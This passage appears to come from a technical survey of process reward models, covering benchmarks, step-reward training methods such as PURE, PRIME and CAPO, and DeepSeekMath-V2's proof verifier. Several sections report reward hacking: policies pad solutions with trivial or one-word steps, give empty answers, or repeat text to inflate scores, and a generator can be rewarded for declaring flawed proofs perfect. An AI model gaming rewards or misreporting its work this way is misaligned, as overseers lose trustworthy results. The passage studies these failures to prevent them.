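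PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels do badly on this test. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists two PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The one trained on PRM800K averages 56.5, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels averages 28.9. One would expect the lower score, because the test requires finding the error and Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of recovering from it.

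### Learning without any labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) uses neither step labels nor an answer key. To test a guess about where the first mistake is, the method inserts a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the mistaken one, then measures the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to these signs. For example, the model might give a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.4 after step 2 and 0.7 after step 3, each time assuming the earlier steps were correct.

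| Supposed first mistake | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.25 |

Gadetsky and colleagues' main innovation is to place several marked solutions one after another in a single prompt, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train the process reward model (PRM) to propose mistake locations that make the whole batch plausible. A batch can also look plausible just because every solution has its mistake marked at the same position, so they had to correct for this.

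With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 when the same model scored each solution separately. The PRM trained on PRM800K still scored higher. The method's training also involved some human input. It used the PRM800K solutions without their labels, but most of those solutions had been selected partly using an answer key and a PRM trained on human labels.

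### TIPS: step marks from a verdict on the answer

TIPS, the method of Fan and colleagues, needs an answer key but no step labels. It trains a generative reward model, which reasons about a solution in words, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the answer is right. The model's reward is 1 if that judgment is correct and 0 otherwise, so the step marks do not affect the reward.

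They improve anyway because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a correct verdict also reinforces the reasoning and step marks that came before it. When careful checking leads to better verdicts, training makes careful checking more common. GRPO's lack of separate credit for each token is usually a weakness, but it is useful here.

Fan and colleagues derive a bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

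$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

Here $Z$ is the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ whether the solution is right and $R$ what the model represents before it reasons. $P_e$ is the error rate of the verdicts, $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and $H_b$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event. Suppose the model can't tell beforehand whether a solution is right (1 bit of uncertainty), its verdicts are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits) and the true step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about whether the solution is right. The reasoning must then contain at least $1 - 0.47 - 0.1 = 0.43$ bits of information about the steps. The bound applies to the reasoning, so the step marks printed afterwards may still be inaccurate.

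Training on 3,200 solutions raised the average ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2. The score of a Qwen3 version without built-in long reasoning rose from 63.8 to 77.7. When Fan and colleagues had this version give its labels without reasoning first, its score rose by only 0.7 points.

The method can fail with a weaker starting model. An older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept getting better at judging the final answer, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It had probably learned to recognise wrong solutions without locating the error.

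### ProcessBench scores in 2026

The table gives F1 scores on the easiest and hardest of ProcessBench's four parts, and the average over all four. All but one row come from Fan and colleagues. "Prompted" models received instructions but were not trained as PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and GenPRM combine Monte Carlo estimates with judgements from a stronger model. ImplicitPRM derives step scores from a model trained on outcomes, using a log ratio like the one in DPO.

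| Model | Labels used | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4B | Outcomes | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompted | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | Prompted | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Monte Carlo and stronger model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM, 32B | Monte Carlo and stronger model | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
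| PRM800K-trained, 7B | Human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Unsupervised PRM, 14B (Gadetsky and colleagues) | None | 58.3 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| ImplicitPRM, 4B | Outcomes | 56.8 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-trained, 7B | Monte Carlo | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

Writing out the reasoning seems to matter more than human step labels. The models differ in size and age, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, but the top six include two general chat models and a reasoning model from 2024, none trained as a PRM for this comparison. The table has no newer OpenAI reasoning model, so prompted models can probably score above 87.9.

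Outcome labels can also work without written reasoning. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a PRM trained on the assumption that a solution is right only if every step is right, and learns to identify the step that makes a solution wrong. It averages 64.3, and 62.0 when a fifth of the labels are corrupted to mimic cases where a flawed solution reaches the right answer.

A high ProcessBench score does not ensure better selection. TIPS raised the reasoning model's F1 by 25 points, but its accuracy in choosing the best of eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. A perfect selector would have reached 78.1%. In a similar test by Gadetsky and colleagues, all the PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including their unsupervised one at 60.1%. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and one trained on PRM800K tied at 60.4%. To select well, a PRM only has to rank a sound solution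 above flawed ones, which it can do without pinpointing the flaws.

### Beyond mathematics

*PRO-Step* (2026) points out that most work on PRMs still concerns formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. It extends step marking to systems that look up documents, where a step must both follow logically and have support in the retrieved text. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses synthetic training data to cover several subjects. Its labelling rules count even a true step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort.

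Researchers have also built PRMs for medicine and laboratory work. *BioPRM* (2026) marks each step of a biological protocol and names the type of error. VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of problems with images, has 26,950 human step labels on 2,866 solutions, according to *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026).

*Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) treats the statements in a doctor's note as steps. In one example, its PRM gives a score of 0.0067 to an invented treatment plan that includes ibuprofen. The same note also leaves out an MRI scan. A missing item isn't a step, so the PRM needs a separate score for completeness.

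The work of agents, which act through software tools, is even harder to mark step by step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a single action often isn't clearly right or wrong, so developers have to estimate its correctness from the eventual result. An agent may also fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, which leaves no wrong step to find. On AgentProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in an agent's work, TIPS raised the reasoning model's accuracy from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics.

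Training in one field also doesn't carry over reliably to another. The survey by Liu and colleagues finds that many reward models perform worse when the subject, the difficulty or even the format of the reasoning changes, especially models that output a score without writing an assessment first.

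## Step scores as rewards during training

A process reward model (PRM) that only picks the best of several finished solutions does not change how the policy writes. If its scores are used as rewards in reinforcement learning, they affect every later solution, and the policy may learn to write steps that score well without solving the problem. The reason to take this risk is credit assignment. Zhang's (2026) survey of the subject, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, treats PRMs as a credit assignment method because scoring each step divides up a reward that would otherwise come only at the end.

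### Where step scores enter the advantage

PPO usually calculates each token's advantage by generalised advantage estimation:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ and $V_t$ is the value function's estimate just before that token. The discount γ shrinks later rewards, and λ sets how much the calculation relies on actual rewards instead of the value function. With a PRM, each step's score becomes $r_t$ at the last token of that step, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

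If γ and λ are both 1, the advantage at step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onward, minus $V_t$. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and the value function predicted remaining totals of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 before them. The actual totals are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.8, so the advantages are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, and training discourages only the middle step.

Basic GRPO does not use step scores. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version that normalises step scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

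Both calculations add up step scores, so a policy can increase its reward by writing more steps. Three sound steps scored 0.8 each total 2.4. Ten trivial steps scored 0.9 each and one fatal mistake scored 0.2 total 9.2, so the wrong solution gets almost four times as much reward.

Normalising the scores doesn't fix this. If these two solutions form a GRPO group, a score of 0.8 becomes −0.16, 0.9 becomes +0.40 and 0.2 becomes −3.51. The first step then gets an advantage of −0.48 in the sound solution and +0.48 in the padded one. If the padded solution begins with its mistake, training makes that mistake more likely.

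*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that averages the step scores, combines the average with a reward for correctness and assigns the result to the last token. Here the sound solution averages 0.80 and the padded one 0.84, so the padded solution still scores higher on this measure, though the correctness reward can easily outweigh such a small gap. The method also no longer credits each step separately.

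### Nonsense steps, and two ways to stop them

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw PPO exploit a PRM in this way. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics with a reward for correct answers, then tried adding scores from an outcome reward model (ORM) or a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels.

Training with only the reward for right answers raised accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. The ORM made no difference, probably because the answer key already shows whether an answer is right, which an ORM can only estimate. With the PRM, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Normalising the step scores as in *DeepSeekMath* only delayed the drop, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

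One question asked for the tenth term of a number sequence. The policy trained with the PRM wrote vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, followed by many steps that each contained a single word or an emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score added to the total, which reached 146, compared with the 5 given for a right answer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues tested two remedies, called Clip and Delta. Write $s_k$ for the PRM's score of step $k$ in a solution with $K$ steps. Clip subtracts a threshold η and removes anything above zero:

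$$r_k=\min(s_k-\eta,\ 0)$$

With η = 0.7, every sound or trivial step in the earlier example receives a reward of 0 and the fatal mistake receives −0.5, so the sound solution has the higher total. Adding more steps cannot raise a total above zero.

Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}s_k-s_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ s_k & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

The last step gets no step reward because the reward for a right answer already covers it. The total from step $k$ onwards is

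$$(s_k-s_{k+1})+(s_{k+1}-s_{k+2})+\dots+s_{K-1}=s_k$$

Each later score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 become rewards of 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. Summing the rewards from each of the first three steps to the end gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the steps' own scores. Since a PRM score is at most 1, the step rewards for a whole solution can't add up to more than 1, however long the solution is.

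With Delta alone, the padded solution still earns more than the sound one, 0.9 in total against 0.8, but this 0.1 gap is far too small to outweigh the 5 points for a right answer.

The table shows accuracy on MATH for six Qwen models. "Greedy" means the model always chose the most probable token, and "sampled" means it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Model | Greedy, before RL | Greedy, right answers only | Greedy, with Clip and Delta | Sampled, before RL | Sampled, right answers only | Sampled, with Clip and Delta |
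|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 24.9% | 30.6% | 31.4% | 16.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2-Math 1.5B | 70.0% | 70.3% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 66.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 76.0% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 57.5% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 48.3% | 56.4% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | 75.3% | 76.4% | 76.0% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 83.3% | 83.2% | 83.4% | 52.8% | 80.0% | 81.2% |

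Clip and Delta made the PRM safe to use, but the PRM added little. Greedy accuracy was on average 0.4 points higher than when training rewarded only correct answers, which is about 20 more of the 5,000 test problems solved, and it fell for one model. Sampled accuracy rose for all six models, by 1.2 points on average.

### PURE: the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out a mismatch between the two uses of a PRM. For best-of-n, developers often judge a solution by its lowest step score, since one bad step can ruin it, but reinforcement learning adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. In the running example, the sound solution then scores clearly higher, with a minimum of 0.8 against 0.2 for the other.

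PURE defines the value of a step as the expected minimum of the rewards from that step on. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return at step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

All steps up to the worst one receive its score, because they led the policy to it. Later steps receive nothing, because they can't change the minimum.

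To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transform the scores and let the code add them up as usual:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

The fractions add up to one, so the total is a weighted average that can't grow with the number of steps. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step. Cheng and colleagues trained with $T = 0.1$, which gives the sound solution a total of 0.80 and the padded one 0.21. At $T = 1$ the totals would be 0.80 and 0.78, so the method needs a low temperature to separate the two clearly.

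In one of their training examples, the policy wrote three steps of planning and six steps of solution, and the PRM gave the wrong steps negative scores. When the scores were summed, the planning steps had returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all six solution steps had negative returns. A policy trained on such returns learns to write planning steps without solving the problem. With the transformed scores, all nine returns were slightly negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest return.

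The advantage combines these returns with a verifiable reward $r^v$ for the whole answer, if there is one:

$$A_{i,t}=\Big(r^v_i-\operatorname{mean}_{k\neq i} r^v_k\Big)+\Big(\sum_{j\ge t} r^{*}_{i,j}-b_i\Big)$$

Here $b_i$ is the average of the same sum over token positions in the other answers. This is the RLOO version. The GRPO version uses the whole group's mean in each bracket and divides each bracket by a standard deviation. Unlike the outcome part, the step part changes from token to token within an answer.

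The choice of baseline can strongly affect what the policy learns. Cheng and colleagues also tried subtracting the other answers' average per-step reward from the reward at each step. This penalized each additional step, so the policy learned to write its entire answer as one very long step.

### Results on three base models

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared verifiable rewards, PRM scores, and a mixture in which only a tenth of the problems had a known answer. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

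| Reward | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Verifiable only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM only, minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM, minimum, plus a tenth of the answers | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Training on the sum of the step scores, rather than their minimum, collapsed at training step 25, with or without the known answers. By step 80, average benchmark accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below Qwen2.5-Math 7B's starting accuracy. Training on the minimum matched the MATH-500 accuracy of verifiable rewards in about 30% as many training steps. This saving doesn't count the human labels behind the PRM or the time needed to score every step.

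The policy could still exploit the PRM when it was the only source of reward. Around step 270, the policy began to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." This PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for such a line can't reflect the fact that nothing follows. The table doesn't show the resulting decline because it reports the best checkpoint from each run. Having the correct answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent the decline.

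The highest figure in the table, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC23, a 40-problem benchmark where the mixture scored 82.5% and the other two rewards each scored 60.0%. Without AMC23, the mixture's lead over verifiable rewards on that model shrinks from 5 points to 0.6. On the other two models, the lead without AMC23 is about 3.5 points, so mixing seems to help, but by less than the best result suggests.

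A verifiable reward doesn't prevent every collapse. In a run that combined both rewards but doubled the step scores, the policy began to produce very long, repetitive answers that still ended correctly. The answer checker accepted them, the PRM didn't penalize them, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating the repetitive answers as wrong didn't help much, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the filter missed.

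### PRIME: step rewards from outcome labels

PURE's PRM stays fixed while the policy changes, which gives the policy time to find its mistakes. Updating the PRM would normally require new step labels, and Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that Monte Carlo labels take about ten times as many sampled answers as whole-answer labels. Their method, PRIME, avoids step labels by using an implicit PRM, introduced in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward for a token is

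$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is a language model that acts as the reward model. With β = 0.1, a token earns +0.07 if $\pi_\phi$ gives it a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2. It earns −0.11 if the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3.

The token rewards add up to a score for the whole answer, and applying σ to that score gives the predicted probability that the answer is right. Comparing this prediction with the answer key is enough to train the model.

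PRIME starts the policy and the reward model from the same fine-tuned model. In each round, the policy generates several answers per problem, and a checker marks them right or wrong. PRIME then drops problems that fail an accuracy filter, calculates the token rewards and updates the reward model on the same answers. It calculates returns separately for the token rewards and the outcome reward, adds them to get the advantage, and updates the policy with PPO's clipped loss. If padded wrong answers start getting high scores, the next update should lower those scores, because the checker marks the answers wrong.

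Cui and colleagues report that PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples than training with outcome rewards alone and improved final results by 6.9%. Updating the reward model during training was essential to this result. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues is less favourable to PRIME. On their five benchmarks, the published PRIME model averages 48.9%, while their own model trained on verifiable rewards averages 48.3%. Both models started from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, but their training data differed.

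PRIME's token rewards are also poor at locating mistakes. Models that derive step scores this way reach only about 40 on ProcessBench, as the previous section showed. PRIME's success therefore suggests that step rewards can speed up training without locating errors precisely, as long as the reward model is updated as the policy changes.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) uses scores for unfinished answers as value estimates instead of step rewards. It adds two loss terms to the training of an ordinary reward model so that the model's output at each token predicts the final score. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy at picking the better of two answers from their first halves rose from 60.1% to 88.9%. PPO can then use this model as both its reward model and its value function. Sharing one model cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%, and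 the trained policy was just as good. Because PPO uses value estimates as a baseline, a policy can't increase its reward by adding steps with high estimates, as it can with step rewards.

### CAPO: penalties from a written critique

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, don't train a PRM at all. They prompt an existing model with 70 or 72 billion parameters to read a whole solution and list its wrong steps. They collect four such critiques and count a step as wrong if at least half of them, or in another version all of them, list it. Every token then gets the reward

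$$R_t=W_{\text{whole}}\,r^v-W_{\text{process}}\,\mathbb 1[t\text{ is in a wrong step}]$$

where $r^v$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. With weights of 2 and 1, there are four possible rewards.

| | Token in a sound step | Token in a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | +2 | +1 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | −1 |

CAPO computes each token's advantage by subtracting the mean reward over all tokens in the group and dividing by the standard deviation, without summing these rewards along the answer. Suppose a group has one sound, correct answer of 100 tokens and one wrong answer with 50 tokens in sound steps and 50 in wrong ones. The advantages are +0.96 for tokens in the correct answer, −0.58 for those in the wrong answer's sound steps and −1.35 for those in its wrong steps. Basic GRPO would give every token in the wrong answer an advantage of −1.

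The weights must be chosen carefully. If both are 2, a wrong step in a correct answer earns 0, the same as a sound step in a wrong answer. When the penalty was too large, Xie and colleagues saw answers get longer and rewards per token rise while accuracy fell. The policy had learned to write long strings of simple, correct steps, so padding can increase reward even when step scores are not summed.

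On four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the best version of CAPO beat GRPO by 1.7 to 3.6 points on average in mathematics. The best voting rule varied from model to model, and choosing it after seeing the results overstates the gain. With a single critique, CAPO did worse than GRPO on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5 7B, where GRPO was a weak baseline because it had brought no improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

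### When step rewards beat an outcome reward

So far, step rewards have sped up training more than they have improved final accuracy. PURE needed about a third of the steps and PRIME well under half the samples, and Zhang cites a report that another method, SPRO, trains 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO. Accuracy gains are mostly a few points or less. This makes sense when there is an answer key, because the outcome reward already defines the goal and step rewards mainly help the policy reach it sooner.

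Xie and colleagues found that step penalties could slow down early training. The penalties became most useful later, when many of the policy's answers were right and training had to favor the better-reasoned ones. Step rewards are most clearly useful when known answers are scarce. Cheng and colleagues got better results with a PRM and about 800 known answers than with all 8,000 and no PRM.

These comparisons mostly measure final-answer accuracy, which is weak evidence of whether the reasoning improved. Step rewards could have reduced flawed reasoning, as process-based feedback did in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, without changing these results.

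*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) reports that interest in process rewards declined after simple outcome rewards proved very effective, and DeepSeek dropped PRMs from its training of R1. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge a PRM by the policy it trains. Results from Gao, Xu and colleagues support this. PRMs that help with selection made the policy much worse when used as training rewards.

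Agents have revived interest in using step scores as rewards. Zhang considers one reward per answer adequate for a single piece of reasoning, but an agent may take over 100 turns and produce several hundred thousand tokens. If it calls the wrong tool at turn 3, GRPO penalises every correct action that follows as heavily as the mistake. Zhang calculates that in a 100-turn task, the training signal for each action is roughly 100 times noisier than in single-turn reasoning.

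*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) adds a separate term for each action to GRPO's advantage:

$$A^{\text{total}}_{i,j}=A^{\text{outcome}}_i+\Omega\,r^{\text{proc}}_{i,j}$$

where $r^{\text{proc}}_{i,j}$ is the process reward for action $j$ and Ω is its weight. The difficulty is getting a reliable reward for an action that nobody can easily check. According to *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), using a separate language model to judge each step adds cost and makes training depend on how well calibrated the judge is. *RSPO* (2026) warns that step rewards can speed up an agent's training but may conflict with the outcome reward.

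*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives an example in which step rewards reflected progress that the outcome reward did not. In one task from TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line work, a 27-billion-parameter agent failed before training and after 40 and 80 training steps, so the outcome reward was −1 each time. Over those three attempts, the share of stages judged successful rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. The agent solved the task at training step 120. This is one selected task, scored afterwards, so it doesn't show that the step rewards caused the progress.

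Developers can also use step scores without using them as rewards. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses process feedback only to decide how to allocate a limited number of sampled attempts, and trains the agent on the outcome reward alone. A misleading step score can then waste computation, but the agent gets no reward for producing steps that score well.

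## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof checker as the reward

Rewarding correct final answers can also reward faulty reasoning. It doesn't work for proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion, so the reward has to depend on whether the argument is valid.

In November 2025, DeepSeek addressed both difficulties in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) by training a language model to check proofs and using its scores as the reward for a model that writes them. The researchers had found that models trained on final answers often call a proof valid despite obvious logical flaws. But people can find faults in a proof without a reference solution, so the researchers expected that a model could learn to do so too.

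### A verifier trained on expert scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads and other problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so they had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample:

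- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier is a generative reward model that reads the problem and the proof, writes an analysis of any faults and ends with a score $s'$. If the expert's score was $s$, the verifier's reward is $1-|s'-s|$, as long as its response has the required format. For example, if the expert gave a fatally flawed proof 0, the verifier earns 0.5 for scoring it 0.5 and nothing for scoring it 1.

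This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can receive it while misidentifying the error. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert gave it 0. A verifier that misses the division but flags a correct induction step can also score the proof 0 and receive the full reward. Its analysis would be little help to anyone trying to repair the proof.

### Checking the checker

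To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added what they call meta-verification. Experts scored the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second model learned to predict these scores. It checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became a product:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

In the example, the invented fault makes $R_{\text{meta}}$ zero, so the checker no longer gets any reward for its correct score. Shao and colleagues then trained a single model to do both kinds of checking.

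On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's proof scores stayed the same. Some of the gain in quality could be overoptimisation, because the verifier had been trained to get high scores from the same meta-verifier.

The meta-verifier checks only the faults that an analysis reports. Under its instructions, an analysis that reports no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score reward penalises a missed fault, and it can do so only if the proof is labelled correctly.

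### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The proof generator could improve a proof when someone else pointed out its faults. But when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found errors. They therefore made self-assessment part of its reward. The generator writes a proof followed by an analysis in the verifier's format, ending with a score $s'$ for its own work. With $s$ now standing for the verifier's score and $m$ for the meta-verification score of the self-analysis, a correctly formatted response earns

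$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

The table applies this to three invented proofs, each with an accurate and an inaccurate self-assessment.

| Proof and verifier's score | Generator's assessment of it | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal error (0) | Describes the error, scores it 0 | 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error (0) | Declares it perfect | 0 + 0.24 × 0 × 1 | 0 |
| Minor error (0.5) | Describes the error, scores it 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 | 0.62 |
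| Minor error (0.5) | Declares it perfect | 0.38 + 0.24 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.50 |
| Sound (1) | Declares it perfect | 0.76 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| Sound (1) | Invents an error, scores it 0.5 | 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.5 × 0 | 0.76 |

For the same fatally flawed proof, the model receives a reward of 0.24 if it admits the error and nothing if it declares the proof perfect. With a minor error, the difference shrinks to 0.12, partly because the meta-verifier accepts an analysis that lists no faults. A sound proof receives a much higher reward than a failed proof with an accurate account of its errors, so the model's best strategy is to find and fix errors before finishing the response.

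A self-assessment counts as "honest" here if it agrees with the verifier. Suppose a proof has a fatal error that the verifier overlooks with probability $q$. Declaring the proof perfect then earns an average of $0.24q$ for the self-assessment, and describing the error earns $0.24(1-q)$. If the verifier misses this kind of error more than half the time, training favours declaring the proof perfect.

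### Labels from repeated checking

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, several rounds of meta-verification vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets a 1. They discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

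In the last two training rounds, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

Repetition helps because one analysis may miss a subtle fault that another finds, and confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If each analysis had an independent 20% chance of finding the fault, 16 analyses would find it at least once 97% of the time. Real analyses are far from independent. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a verifier for university-level proofs that rejected 77% of flawed proofs in a single check. On a test set of 94 proofs, 15% of flawed proofs passed eight checks in a row, whereas almost none would have if the verifier's errors had been independent. Most flawed proofs that passed one check would therefore pass all eight, and DeepSeek's procedure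 would label such proofs as perfect.

### Results with and without heavy search

The results of 2025 came from three settings that differ greatly in how much computation they used and in who judged the proofs.

| Setting | Computation per problem | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot proofs | 8 separate proofs | DeepSeek's verifier | Beat GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of a 91-problem test |
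| Revision | 32 runs of up to 8 attempts | DeepSeek's verifier | Average scores on 31 olympiad-level problems rose with more attempts |
| Heavy search | 64 first proofs with 64 analyses each, then up to 16 rounds of revision | Human experts | IMO 2025: 5 of 6 problems. Putnam 2024: 118 of 120 points |

The IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. The Putnam is a North American competition for undergraduates, and the best human score that year was 90. The model also fully solved four of six problems from China's 2024 national olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth.

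In the heavy search, the first batch alone required 4,096 analyses per problem. Each revision round then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and produced up to 512 new proofs. The search stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The contest results therefore show what the system could do with thousands of attempts and checks, and a single response would do much worse on problems this hard. The one-shot comparison is also weaker evidence, because its judge was a version of the verifier that DeepSeek's generator had been trained to satisfy.

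AI has since proved much harder results. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

### One score for a whole argument

DeepSeek's reward is process-based feedback in the sense that the verifier checks the steps, so a true conclusion reached by a bad argument scores low. But the generator receives one number for the whole response, and DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, so a fatal error in one line counts against every line. The verifier's analysis may show exactly where the error is, but this doesn't affect the credit each line receives in training. The generator does use the analysis during the search, to revise the proof.

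A single score avoids the padding problem of adding up per-step scores. It can also reflect how much an error matters. Kong and colleagues had experts read each proof to the end because models often make a harmless slip before the error that ruins the argument. If the experts had stopped at the first mistake, they would often have labeled the slip instead.

Proof steps can still be labelled without human annotators. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A model wrote each step in both ordinary prose and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. Lean then checked the steps in order. *LeanPRM* labelled the steps before the first failure correct, and the failing step and all later ones incorrect. A second model removed cases where the error was only in the Lean code. This produced 152,005 step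 labels on 10,634 proofs.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on these labels judged every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, compared with 60.3% when trained the same way on PRM800K's human labels. It also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. On the fourth, ProcessBench, it scored 74.9 and the PRM800K version scored 83.0, perhaps because most ProcessBench problems have a final answer, like those in PRM800K.

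The Lean labels are also noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labelled wrong from each of the two most common error types, and judged 13 in each group to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of these mislabelled steps to the failure of their Lean versions.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

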